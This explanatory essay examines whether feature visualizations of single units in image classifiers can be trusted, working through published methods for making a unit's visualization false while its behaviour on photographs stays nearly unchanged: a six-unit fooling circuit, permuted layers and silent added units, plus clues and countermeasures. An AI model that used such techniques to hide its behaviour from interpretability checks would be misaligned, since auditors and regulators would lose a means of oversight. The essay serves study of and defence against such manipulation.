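# Can one unit's visualization be trusted when the other units in the network are unchecked?

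## What is a single-unit visualization, and what would it mean to trust it?

A feature visualization is a synthetic image that excites one small part of a neural network as strongly as possible. Researchers use these images to learn what each part of an image-recognition network responds to, roughly as a neuroscientist looks for the stimulus that makes a single brain cell fire. The technique is part of interpretability, which tries to explain in human terms how trained networks turn inputs into outputs. It dates from 2009, and many people know it from the dreamlike pictures of fur, eyes and wheels that researchers at Google published in 2017.

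People read each image as a picture of what its part of the network detects, but a network has thousands of parts. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on the method, counts over 5,000 channels in Inception V1 (or GoogLeNet), the network used in much of this research. Someone who has studied fifty of the images has seen about one percent of them. How the images are made partly determines whether those fifty are accurate and whether they support any conclusion about the rest.

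### Layers, units and activations

A small classifier might sort photographs into cats, dogs and cars. It receives each photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. In a convolutional layer, a small pattern of weights slides over the grid and produces a number at every position, high where the image matches the pattern and low elsewhere. The map of numbers from one pattern is called a channel. An early layer might have sixteen channels, for edges at various angles and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into textures and then into things like paws or wheels. The final layer is fully connected and has three neurons, whose outputs are the scores for cat, dog and car.

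A unit is one neuron of a fully connected layer or one channel of a convolutional layer, and its activation is the value it outputs for a given image. A neuron usually computes u(x) = ReLU(Wx + b), which multiplies the inputs x by learned weights W, adds a constant b, and replaces a negative result with zero. A channel outputs a map of values, so researchers who want a single number average the map over all positions.

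Training adjusts the network's weights until the final scores come out right. It ties each unit in the last layer to a class, so people know beforehand what those units should respond to. Nobody assigns roles to the units in earlier layers, so people have to discover what, for example, channel 4 of a middle layer responds to.

### Activation maximization

One way to find out what channel 4 responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the channel most strongly. These are the unit's top natural images. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that the search need not be limited to existing photographs. In a method they called activation maximization, one adjusts the pixels themselves to look for the input, real or not, that gives the unit its highest activation.

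1. Freeze the network's weights and start from an image of random noise.
2. Run the image x through the network and read off the chosen unit's activation, f(x).
3. Compute the gradient of f(x) with respect to the image, which gives, for every pixel value, how much the activation would change if that value rose a little. Then move all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation: x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x, where η is the step size.
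4. Regularize: apply some pressure that keeps the image smooth or natural-looking.
5. Repeat until the activation hardly rises any more, or for a fixed number of steps. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use 1,000 steps, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used 2,560.

Steps 2 and 3 use the same calculus as ordinary training with the roles swapped, since training adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone. In one line, the procedure looks for

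x* = argmaxₓ [ f(x) − λ · R(x) ]

where argmax means "the x that makes the bracket largest", R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Setting λ to zero leaves plain activation maximization, x* = argmax f(x). The search climbs from wherever it started, so it finds a local maximum, which need not be the highest one there is.

The penalty matters a good deal for trust because without it the search produces high-frequency static instead of a recognizable object. The unit responds strongly to this static, which occurs in no photograph; Olah and colleagues liken it to an optical illusion for neural networks. Researchers have therefore tried many kinds of regularization. Some penalize differences between neighbouring pixels. Olah and colleagues shift, rotate and rescale the image a little at random before every step, so that only patterns robust to such changes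 survive. This serves the same purpose as R(x) without being a literal penalty term. Other researchers restrict the search to images that a second, generative network can produce. This gives the most photorealistic pictures, but Olah and colleagues note that it may be unclear which parts of the picture came from the unit and which from the generative network.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced several new regularizers because earlier ones gave less recognizable images. Recognizability to a human is a sensible goal, but choosing regularizers for it does not ensure that the images are accurate about the unit. More recently, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows a neuron's top natural images beside the output of three current synthesis methods, and the results do not agree with one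 another. The paper's interpretation is that the neuron mixes several factors. Differences between the methods' built-in biases could also produce a mismatch, and this kind of display cannot separate the two explanations.

### What the method's authors claimed for it

Erhan and colleagues worked with two kinds of small network, trained on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. They started the search for each unit from nine different noise images and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They then fed each unit's optimal pattern to the other units and found that it mostly excited the unit it came from. They concluded only that the pattern "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". On patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single optimum, and they thought it was perhaps unrealistic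 to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer unit as images grew. Inception V1 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have about 125 times as many pixels as those patches.

Olah and colleagues claimed that optimization separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely appears alongside it in photographs. *Learned Features* gives the example of a channel whose top natural images all show a dog with a tennis ball, which leaves open whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both. On Olah and colleagues' account, optimization does not favor adding a ball that does nothing for the activation. They also said that feature visualization would never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself, and that photographs have the advantage of variety. A dataset contains images that excite a unit strongly, moderately and barely, while optimization usually yields one extreme example.

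Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared synthetic and natural images directly in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Ten participants saw reference images that activated a channel of Inception V1 very strongly or very weakly, then picked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were correct 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with natural ones, where guessing would give 50%. In a second experiment, with only one strongly activating reference image, the figures were 65% and 73%. The synthetic images therefore helped participants predict what would activate a unit, but natural images helped more.

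Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from these numbers. The new photographs came from the extremes of each channel's activation range, so participants never had to judge an intermediate case. Natural reference images also resemble natural test images in ways that synthetic ones cannot, which may explain part of the gap, though this advantage is fair if the aim is to predict responses to photographs.

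### Three conclusions from one picture

Suppose the visualization of channel 4 in the small classifier shows a dog's snout. A viewer may conclude any of the following:

- Channel 4 responds to dog snouts in photographs.
- The other channels' visualizations are as accurate as this one.
- The network recognizes dogs by their snouts.

It is easy to slide from one to the next, but they need different evidence.

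To check whether the picture is true of channel 4, we compare it with what channel 4 does on real images. We call a unit honest if its visualization matches what it responds to on natural images, and misleading if the visualization shows something else. A unit can also fall between the two. Olah and colleagues discuss a unit whose visualization shows eyes and downward curves, which might suggest that it responds to the tops of dogs' heads. When they made the search produce several different images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they revised their interpretation to fur texture. The photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon of about the right colour and texture. The original picture was a genuine optimum, but the obvious interpretation of it was too narrow.

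A starker example, from Ferenc Huszár, appears in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020). Imagine a unit that responds to Gaussian noise, which looks like television static. The optimal input for that unit may be a plain grey square. This can happen if the unit's activation follows the probability density of the noise. The density is highest at the average image, which is uniform grey, but a noise image with d independent pixel values almost always lies about √d standard deviations away from it, in a thin shell where everything looks like static. So the search can find the true maximum and still return a picture unlike anything the unit normally responds to.

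Inspecting a visualization closely is not enough to show that it can be trusted. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) notes that the method typically still needs a person to inspect the results and decide whether they are reasonable. That person would be suspicious of a grey square, but not of a crisp picture of a car, even if the unit that produced it actually responds to dogs.

The conclusion about the other channels is an inference from a sample. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), which announced Olah and colleagues' article, in effect asserts it for a whole network by stating that the team can visualize what every neuron of GoogLeNet detects. The units share a network, a training run and a visualization method, so success on some of them is a reason to expect success on others. Borowski and colleagues found a little support for this, since their participants did only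 slightly better on channels hand-picked for interpretability than on random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. But each picture is the result of a separate search, and no step of that search checks one unit's result against another's. The inference also depends on the assumption that nobody has deliberately created an exception. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues created one with a fooling circuit, six connected units that give one unit a false visualization while its response to photographs stays almost unchanged.

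The conclusion about how the network recognizes dogs goes further, since channel 4 may respond to snouts without the network using it much. Leavitt and Morcos list three "potentially misleading assumptions" that visualizations encourage: that the picture is representative of the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a clearly delineated part of the task or the network's behaviour, and that the neuron's behaviour is representative of the network's. Only the first assumption is about visualization itself. The other two could fail even for a unit we understand perfectly. Leavitt and Morcos cite a text network with a well-known neuron that tracks sentiment. When Donnelly and Roegiest ablated the neuron (switched it off to see what changed), the network could still label sentiment almost as well as before.

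None of the three is about whether the other units' pictures are accurate. Leavitt and Morcos come close when they object to treating a unit as "representative of other units", but they are concerned there with what the units do. Someone could accept that every unit does something different and still assume, without looking, that every picture is right.

### Two definitions of unreliability

Geirhos and colleagues give a definition of an unreliable visualization method, once in prose and once as a formula. In the prose version, a method is unreliable if one can change a unit's visualization without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. The formula is

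∃ u, v ∈ U : m(u) = m(v) ∧ ¬(u ∼ v)

Here U is the set of all possible units, m(u) is the visualization that the method m gives for unit u, and u ∼ v means that the two units behave alike. Under the formula, a method is unreliable if two units have the same visualization but behave differently. The paper presents this as the formal expression of the prose, but the prose describes the reverse case, in which the behaviour stays the same while the visualization changes.

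Two units from the small classifier are enough to show the difference. One responds to dogs and the other to cars, and at first their visualizations show this accurately. Someone then rewires the dog unit so that it also responds to purple spirals, far more strongly than it does to dogs. No photograph in the test set contains purple spirals, so the unit behaves exactly as before on that set, but the search for its strongest input now produces spirals. The same person then rewires the car unit in the same way.

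| State of the two units | Dog unit's picture | Car unit's picture | Has a picture changed while behaviour stayed the same? (prose) | Do the two units share a picture but behave differently? (formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | dog | car | no | no |
| Dog unit rewired | spirals | car | yes | no |
| Both rewired | spirals | spirals | yes | yes |

Rewiring only the dog unit makes its picture false, but the two units' pictures still differ, so the pair does not meet the formula's condition. Someone who compared only these two units and relied on the formula alone would find nothing wrong.

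Two units can also have the same visualization but respond very differently to other images, even without tampering. Suppose one unit has activations between 0 and 1, and a second outputs the tenth power of the first unit's activation. The same image maximizes both, so they have the same visualization, and it fairly shows what excites each of them. But a photograph that brings the first unit to 0.7 brings the second to about 0.03. Borowski and colleagues mention a closely related criticism, that a maximally activating image can leave out features that reach only 70% of the maximum.

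Both conditions matter, for different reasons. If a unit's picture can change while its behaviour stays the same, whoever controls the network can choose what an inspector sees. If one picture fits several behaviours, an inspector can't use it to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph, which is the purpose of looking at it, even if nobody has tampered with the network.

Each condition is also very easy to meet. Under the formula, a single pair of units anywhere in the space of possible units makes the method unreliable, and the pair with the tenth power is enough if "behave alike" means identical outputs. A method can therefore be unreliable in this sense and still give a true picture of nearly every unit in a given network. Someone with only a few visualizations needs to know how large the differences in behaviour are, which images they show up on, and how often such units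 occur in networks that people use.

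## How can one unit show a false picture while the units around it show true ones?

It is hard to change a unit's picture without changing its response to photographs, because both depend on the same weights. A change that alters the unit's strongest input will usually alter its response to ordinary images too. Geirhos and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the original weights alone and adding a fooling circuit, which passes on one signal when the network receives a photograph and a different signal when someone runs a visualization.

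### The six units

Geirhos and colleagues started with a trained Inception V1 and picked a unit at random from the last layer. In their worked example it is the unit for feathers. They wanted a substitute that would respond to feathers in photographs but whose visualization would show a donut. The circuit has these parts:

- F is the network's existing feather unit.
- D is the network's existing donut unit.
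- E is an added classifier that takes the input image directly and outputs 1 if the image is natural and 0 if it is synthetic.
- B passes on D's activation when E outputs 0, and outputs zero when E outputs 1.
- C passes on F's activation when E outputs 1, and outputs zero when E outputs 0.
- A adds the outputs of B and C. It is the misleading unit, the one an inspector would visualize in place of F.

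E has an easy job, because no image in the search, from the first noise to the finished picture, looks much like a photograph.

Write x for D's activation, y for F's activation and z for E's output. The rest of the circuit is then

B = max(0, x − kz)

C = max(0, y + kz − k)

A = B + C

where k is a constant at least as large as x and y. These are ordinary neurons of the form ReLU(Wx + b). B, for instance, has a weight of 1 on D, a weight of −k on E and no bias, while C has a weight of 1 on F, a weight of k on E and a bias of −k.

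According to Lemma 1 in the paper, A equals x when z is 0 and y when z is 1. The proof only requires substituting each value of z. With z = 0, B is x, and C becomes max(0, y − k), which is zero because k is at least as large as y. With z = 1, B becomes max(0, x − k), which is zero because k is at least as large as x, and in C the two k's cancel and leave y.

With k = 10 and some made-up activations, the circuit gives the following:

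| Input | D (x) | F (y) | E (z) | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Synthetic image late in the search for A's visualization | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

On both photographs A has the same activation as F. On the synthetic image it has the same activation as D.

The donut photograph shows why k has to be large. If k were 5, B would be max(0, 8 − 5) = 3 and A would be 3.5, so the supposed feather unit would respond noticeably to real donuts. Anyone who looked through its top natural images might then find donuts among the feathers.

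### Why the search ends at a donut

The table gives A's activation on one synthetic image, but a visualization is the result of a long search, so the switch has to hold at every step. The search starts from random noise, where E outputs 0. A therefore has the same activation as D and the same gradient, which determines how the search changes the pixels. F does not affect this gradient, because making the image slightly more feathery would raise y a little but leave y − k negative, so C would still be zero and A's activation would not change. The search changes the pixels to increase D's activation, which produces another synthetic image, and the same thing happens again. If it starts from the same noise and uses the same random shifts, the search on A goes through exactly the same images as a search on D and ends at the same donut.

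Lemma 1 covers only outputs of exactly 0 and 1 from E, and a trained classifier can produce values in between. Going by the formulas, these values probably would not help an inspector much. If E's output rises to 0.1 during the search, with k still at 10, B falls from x to x − 1, so the search can increase A by making the image look more synthetic again.

The donut is only one possible picture. Geirhos and colleagues replaced D with a new unit that had a single filter the size of the input image, with its weights set to the pixel values of the Mona Lisa. A filter multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so its gradient with respect to the pixels is the weights themselves. Each step of the search therefore adds a little more of the Mona Lisa to the image. The resulting visualization was a somewhat distorted but recognizable Mona Lisa, even though the unit being visualized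 still did its original job on photographs.

A second lemma generalizes the argument to any search algorithm and any way of choosing the starting image. Its main condition is that the images the search passes through do not overlap with the natural images. Under that condition, some neural network contains a unit that agrees with D on every image in the search and with F on every natural image, in both cases with probability 1. The proof relies on a large enough network being able to represent the classifier E, so it establishes that such a circuit exists but not how large it must be.

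The condition also applies to the starting image. If an inspector began the search from a photograph of a feather, E would output 1 at the first step and A would behave like F, at least until the image had changed enough for E to output 0. Smaller changes to the method don't seem to matter. Geirhos and colleagues switched off all the random shifts, rotations and rescalings that the standard search applies. The resulting pictures were substantially different, but E still classified them as synthetic with the same accuracy.

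Researchers have used a similar switch against other explanation methods. LIME and SHAP estimate how much each feature of an input contributed to a model's output by querying the model on altered versions of that input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained models that discriminate on real data but appear non-discriminatory under both methods. The attack works because the altered inputs look unlike real data, so a model can behave differently on them. Feature visualization is more vulnerable to this because its inputs are even further from real data than these altered inputs are.

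### What the tampering costs

A differs from F on a photograph only when E makes a mistake. Suppose E outputs 0 for the feather photograph in the table. B is then 0.5, C is max(0, 8 − 10) = 0, and A is 0.5, so A barely responds to the feather. Such errors are rare. E was right on 99.49% of the images that Geirhos and colleagues had held back for testing, including 99.66% of the photographs and 99.31% of the synthetic images.

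Attaching a circuit to every unit in the last layer lowered the network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of photographs for which the correct class gets the highest score, from 69.146% to 68.744%. That is a drop of about 200 photographs out of the 50,000 in the validation set. Top-5 accuracy, which counts a photograph as correct if the right class is among the five highest scores, fell from 88.858% to 88.330%.

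A network with a single fooled unit should lose much less accuracy than the fully fooled network does in the published results. When E misclassifies a photograph, all thousand class scores are wrong in the fully fooled network, but only one is wrong if just the feather unit is fooled. The prediction then changes only if the photograph shows a feather or something that strongly activates the donut unit.

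Geirhos and colleagues also tested photographs that differ from the network's training images. ImageNet-V2 has newly collected photographs of the same classes as ImageNet, and the tampered and original networks made the same prediction on 9,952 of its 10,000 images (99.52%). NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes, so no prediction is correct, but the two networks' predictions can still be compared. They agreed on 5,797 of 5,878 images (98.62%). The networks disagreed almost three times as often on NINCO as on ImageNet-V2, as one would expect if E is more likely to mistake an unusual photograph for a synthetic image. This suggests that the disguise would work less well on stranger inputs, such as medical scans or drawings.

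In a short summary of the work, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues describe the behaviour on natural input as "identical". That is a slight overstatement for the fooling circuit, but the differences are too small to notice from the network's accuracy. An inspector without the original network for comparison would have no reason to find an accuracy of 68.7% suspicious.

### Only one unit is false

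Geirhos and colleagues raise an objection to their own circuit. The circuit gives unit A a false visualization, but units D and F keep their original, accurate ones, so someone who looked at the whole network would see one false picture among many true ones. They reply that this is "already problematic" from a single-unit perspective, because it means we can't trust a unit's visualization.

The objection and the reply both seem partly right, because they concern different kinds of trust. The objection is about the network as a whole. If only unit A, out of the thousand units in the last layer, has a misleading picture, a person who picks a unit at random has a one in a thousand chance of picking it. This hardly matters to someone who wants a general impression of what the layer responds to.

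One picture isn't enough evidence for a claim about its unit, and having many other units with true pictures doesn't help much. A's picture is the same donut as D's, so a person who sees only that image can't tell whether it came from D, which responds to donuts, or from A, which doesn't. Looking more carefully or making the visualization sharper or more natural-looking won't help, because the picture doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two units apart.

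The same three units also meet both of the paper's definitions of an unreliable method, apart from the few photographs that E gets wrong. The prose definition covers A and F, which behave alike on photographs but have different visualizations. The formula covers A and D, which have the same visualization but behave differently on photographs. One unit with a false visualization is enough to meet both definitions, however many units around it have true ones.

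The circuit shows that a unit's picture can be false without looking false, but it doesn't show that any given picture is probably false. How likely that is for a particular unit depends on facts about the network, above all on who built it and whether they had a reason to interfere. If tampering is rare and unrelated to which units people look at, it will leave most pictures of this kind accurate. But if somebody has tampered to hide something, even a rate of one false picture in a thousand shouldn't reassure an inspector, because the false picture will be on the unit they most need to understand.

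Geirhos and colleagues note that participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments did better than chance with visualizations, so people can evidently read some units correctly. But Geirhos and colleagues know of no way to tell in advance whether a unit is one of those or one for which the same reading leads to the wrong conclusion.

An observer can still discover that a unit's picture is false by testing the unit on photographs. Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers should treat their intuitions as a starting point for clear hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. "This unit responds to donuts" is such a hypothesis. Anyone who can run the network can test it by showing A a few hundred photographs of donuts, and A will give about 0.5 each time, as in the table. The false picture of A therefore misleads people who rely on the picture alone much more than people who use it to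 decide what to test. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using visualizations for exploration rather than confirmation and combining them with images from a dataset. They add that this combination is not a guarantee either, because other researchers have found ways to manipulate a unit's top natural images too.

### How plausible is the tampering?

Only someone who builds the network or can modify it before the inspection can install the circuit. An outsider who can only submit images cannot add E or rewire the last layer. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) summarizes the result as showing that an adversary can easily fool feature visualizations while keeping the model's predictive performance. That is accurate for an adversary who has that access to the network.

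Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a startup that wants to hide some of its model's behaviour from a regulator. The startup can change the model however it likes, but it cannot change the visualization method or control its settings or random starting point. The scenario still favours the startup in one respect, because the visualization method stays fixed. A real regulator could start the search from photographs, or could examine the wiring and ask why a separate classifier runs from the input image straight to the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a detector for any particular fooling method is easy to build once the method is known. They expect a new fooling method would then follow, as has happened with attacks on image classifiers and the defences against them.

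Geirhos and colleagues also say that the scenario "may rarely be plausible", that most developers have good intentions, and that they don't know whether it will ever become realistic. For a researcher who trained a network and is studying it out of curiosity, the circuit is no reason to think that any picture is false. The circuit matters much more for audits, which other researchers had proposed as a use for feature visualization. An auditor has to check a network without relying on the builder's good intentions, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization is not a reliable tool for a third party that did not train the model. That conclusion holds even if tampering is rare, because the auditor can't tell from the picture whether it has happened. For everyone else, they offer the circuit mainly as a proof of concept and as a reason to check whether untampered networks also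 process visualizations differently from photographs.

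## Would checking the other units expose the false one, and could all of them be false?

An inspector who doubts unit A's visualization can check the other five units in the fooling circuit, each of which has its own visualization and its own response to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues do not describe such an inspection, but one can derive what the inspector would find from Lemma 1 and the formulas for A, B and C. These findings are derivations, not experimental results, and they hold wherever E classifies the input correctly.

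### A tour of the circuit

D and F, the original network's donut and feather units, would not look suspicious, because their pictures agree with their responses to photographs.

B passes on D's activation only for synthetic images. Its visualization is therefore a good image of a donut, but B stays at zero for photographs, even of donuts, unless E misclassifies them as synthetic. At E's error rate of 0.34% on photographs, this would happen for about 170 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. B's top natural images would be whichever of those 170 activate D most, probably a jumble.

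C, by contrast, passes on F's activation only for photographs, so its top natural images show feathers. On synthetic images its activation and gradient are both zero, so the search has no direction to move in and stays at the random noise it started from.

An inspector could avoid both zeros by reading the units' values before the ReLU. Erhan and colleagues defined the activation they maximized this way, as a unit's total input plus its bias. On that definition, C's value on a synthetic image is y − k, where y is F's activation. This value is negative but still rises with y, so the search would move towards a feather as long as E stayed at 0. B's value on a photograph is x − k, where x is D's activation, so ranking photographs by it would put donuts first.

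E is a small network with six convolutional layers of 16 channels each and a single output, though it looks like one unit in the paper's diagram. It takes its input directly from the pixels, whereas an ordinary last-layer unit takes its input from the previous layer. Its output is close to 1 on nearly every photograph, so it has no meaningful top natural images. Lemma 1 does not determine what its visualization would look like. Visualizing E would mean searching for a synthetic image that E classifies as a photograph, and E's training data contained no images made to be misclassified that way.

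| Unit | Visualization | Response to photographs | Possible clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | donut | donuts | none |
| F | feather | feathers | none |
| E | unknown | about 1 for nearly all of them | takes pixels directly, has no preferences |
| B | donut | zero for nearly all of them | almost never activates |
| C | noise | feathers | the search fails |
| A | donut | feathers | picture and photographs disagree |

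The inspector could also compare the units' activations. A, C and F have the same activation on every photograph that E classifies correctly, about 49,830 of 50,000. Two trained units may respond to similar things, but three units with identical values on that many photographs would be hard to explain unless someone had tampered with the network.

Most of these clues require access to the inner units. If the inspector can see only the network's thousand outputs, with A in F's place, Erhan and colleagues' test would still help. It feeds each unit's optimal pattern to the other units. A's picture is a synthetic donut, and D responds to it exactly as strongly as A does, so the inspector would see two equally high scores for one picture.

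### A second kind of evidence about A

An inspector can detect the problem with A without checking the other units. Its top natural images are feathers and its visualization is a donut, so at least one of them is an incomplete description of the unit. A's class label would also reveal the problem, but units in earlier layers have no labels, so natural images are the main check there.

The contradiction alone does not show which description is wrong. A could be polysemantic (responding to several unrelated things), in which case both descriptions would be correct but incomplete. Photographs of donuts would settle this, because a polysemantic unit of that kind would respond to them and A barely does.

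Researchers have long checked units both by collecting the images that activate them most and by searching numerically for their optimal input. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) applies both checks to a neuron that seemed to respond to faces, using the 48 test images that activated it most, and takes the two results together as confirmation. The paper notes that the top images may partly reflect noise, while the search can stop at a local optimum. Because these weaknesses differ, a mistake in one check is unlikely to reappear in the other.

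Top natural images can also mislead without any tampering. As with the dog and the tennis ball, they may not reveal which object a unit responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, warns that the usual set of nine top images may reflect only one of several kinds of feature the unit prefers.

Somebody could manipulate the top images as well. Geirhos and colleagues point out that an added component could stay at zero for, say, 95% of photographs and affect only the rest, so that the top images no longer match what the unit usually responds to. Unlike faking a visualization, this changes the unit's behaviour on photographs, because the top natural images are part of that behaviour. The unit does respond to the new top images, and they mislead only someone who takes the top 5% as typical of the rest.

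### Whole layers of false pictures

Geirhos and colleagues also made the visualizations of entire layers misleading. In Inception V1, they arranged the circuits so that visualizing each output produced the image for the output 100 places away.

Comparing the outputs with one another would reveal less here than it does with a single fooled unit. The permuted layer has the same thousand pictures as the original, but all are false because each is paired with the wrong unit. Going by Lemma 1, the layer would pass even Erhan and colleagues' test. On a synthetic image, every output has the activation of its own D, and no two outputs share a D, so each picture mainly excites the output it came from, as in the untouched network. The class labels or a few photographs would still expose the false pictures immediately.

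A second fooling method needs no classifier. It relies on silent units, which no training image activates, and on the fact that an optimized image usually activates a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. In *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019), for example, the best of 1,431,167 ImageNet photographs brought one unit of CaffeNet, an older image classifier, to an activation of 40.55, while an optimized image brought it to 72.42.

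Geirhos and colleagues used this gap in a ResNet-50, another standard image classifier. Beside each unit in one layer they added a new one and summed the two:

ȳ = y + Δy

Here y is the original unit's activation, Δy is the added unit's, and ȳ is their sum, which the next part of the network receives and the inspector visualizes. The added unit has a large negative bias, so it stays at zero unless the input activates the original unit more strongly than photographs do. Suppose the added unit for the CaffeNet unit starts to activate when the original reaches 45. No photograph in ImageNet would activate it. The search would raise the original unit's activation as usual, and once that passed 45, the added unit would increasingly determine the search's direction.

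With this method, all 512 units of the ResNet-50 layer had nearly identical visualizations, and top-1 and top-5 accuracy didn't change. On ImageNet-V2 and NINCO, where the fooling circuit had changed some predictions, the altered network made the same predictions as the original on all 15,878 images. The method also worked on an earlier layer and on two layers at once. Starting the search from a photograph might help against the fooling circuit, but it didn't help against this method, because the added units depend on how far the search raises the activation, not on whether the image looks synthetic.

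An inspector would notice 512 identical pictures. But Geirhos and colleagues could choose which images the visualizations showed, so a tamperer could presumably give the units varied pictures.

The silence of the added units is weaker evidence of tampering than it seems, because ordinary training also produces silent units. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) tracked the 3,904 convolutional units of a ResNet-18 through ordinary training and found that a significant fraction became inactive, especially at high learning rates, and that very few recovered. Feeding the finished visualizations to the network and checking whether the silent units activate would be more informative. Added units must activate on these images, since otherwise they could not have changed the images, but there is no particular reason to expect ordinary dead units to do so.

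As another countermeasure, Geirhos and colleagues suggest raising the unit's activation only to some threshold instead of as high as possible. In the CaffeNet example, a search that stopped at 40 would never activate the companion, so the picture would be accurate. They expect attackers to adapt to this and defenders to adapt in turn, a cycle they predict for fooling methods in general.

The cycle may be harder for one side than the other, though. A search that stops early can be evaded only if the added units activate at levels that photographs also reach, and this starts to change the network's behaviour on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to an image that cause a wrong classification. The gap between synthetic and natural activations was smaller in that network,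 and some units had a photograph that activated them slightly more than their visualization did. The team had to base the threshold on the 99th percentile of activations on photographs instead of the maximum, and accuracy fell from 63.924% to 63.784%, a difference of only about 70 photographs in 50,000.

### How far Lemma 2 reaches

Lemma 2 guarantees that a misleading unit can exist if the distributions of natural images and of images in the search have disjoint supports, meaning roughly that no image can come from both. Pixel values have a fixed range, so there is some distance between the two supports, and a large enough network can therefore output exactly 0 on one and exactly 1 on the other.

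The lemma covers one unit at a time, but it extends easily to a layer. If none of a thousand searches ever produces a natural image, all the circuits can share one classifier. So the lemma sets no limit on how many units in a layer can have misleading visualizations.

Geirhos and colleagues call the condition plausible, and E's accuracy supports them. They ran 35 searches for each of the 1,000 class units, took 15 snapshots of each search, and tested E on units left out of its training. Without retraining, E was 99.19% accurate for the adversarially trained ResNet-50. An accuracy below 100% doesn't settle whether the two sets overlap, since a better classifier might separate them completely. The condition seems most likely to fail for methods that restrict the search to the output of a generative network, because those images look most like photographs.

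The lemma concerns only the final output of the network it constructs. It does not establish what the visualizations of the units inside that network look like, so it does not show whether every unit in a network could be misleading.

### Could every unit be misleading?

In their discussion of limitations, Geirhos and colleagues propose as future work networks "where every single unit's visualization is misleading". Their abstract raises the opposite prospect of enforcing structure on networks to make visualizations more reliable. They do not discuss whether a network with only misleading visualizations is possible, and neither of their methods produces one.

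The fooling circuit takes A's false picture from D, whose own picture is accurate. A second circuit could give D a false picture too, but that picture would have to come from another unit. Connections run only from pixels to outputs, so the chain must end at a unit whose picture comes from its own weights.

The permuted last layer has the same limitation. All 1,000 original units remain just before the fooled ones, and their pictures are still true. If the circuits share one E, the end of the network contains these 1,000 originals and 1,000 each of A, B and C. Under a strict reading of the definition, the B and C units are misleading too, because the B units' pictures show things that the units don't respond to in photographs and the C units' pictures show noise. So 3,000 of these 4,000 units are misleading, not counting the units inside E or the rest of the network. The silent-unit method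 also leaves the original units unchanged, so an inspector who visualized y instead of ȳ would see a true picture.

Both methods therefore add units that an inspector can also check, and adding more parts to disguise them would only create more units to check. This problem doesn't affect every possible construction. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, altered a unit's visualization without adding any parts to the network and found that the natural images that most activate it stayed largely the same.

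The first layer is a more basic obstacle. Before any ReLU, a unit there computes w · x + b directly from the pixels x. If the search may only use images of a fixed norm ρ (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values), the largest possible value of w · x is ‖w‖ρ, and the only image that reaches it is

x = ρ · w / ‖w‖

Erhan and colleagues noted that the optimal input is proportional to the filter itself. Without the limit on the norm, the search could keep raising the activation by increasing the contrast. Geirhos and colleagues had a mild form of this problem with filters of this kind, which were hard-coded pictures such as the Mona Lisa. They stopped those searches after as few as 6 steps, instead of the 512 they used elsewhere, because longer searches gave similar but oversaturated images.

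Even a first-layer unit's picture can be misleading, although the picture and the unit's responses both come directly from w, because photographs contain some patterns much more strongly than others. Suppose a filter is made of one part horizontal edge and five parts fine checkerboard, and, with made-up numbers, that photographs contain the edge pattern at strengths of up to 50 and the checkerboard only up to 1. The filter's picture would look like a checkerboard. But edges in photographs would contribute up to 50 to its activation and checkerboards at most 5, so in practice the unit would be an edge detector.

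If the checkerboard were replaced with a vertical edge, which photographs contain about as strongly as a horizontal one, the vertical part would contribute up to 250. The unit would then respond mainly to vertical edges, as its picture suggests. On this reasoning, a first-layer unit can have a false picture only if the picture shows something that photographs hardly contain.

If first-layer filters count as units, it therefore seems impossible for every unit in a network to have a believable picture of the wrong thing. The argument does not rule out a weaker version, in which the first-layer pictures are false but show patterns that rarely occur in photographs.

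### Why agreement among units is weak evidence

Even a proof that some units must have true visualizations would be little help in judging a particular unit's. A network's edge detectors can all have true visualizations while a unit ten layers later has a false one.

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 1% chance that someone has tampered with A and nothing else, and then confirms that the pictures of the other 999 outputs are true. Those pictures would be the same whether or not someone had tampered with A, so the chance should stay at 1%.

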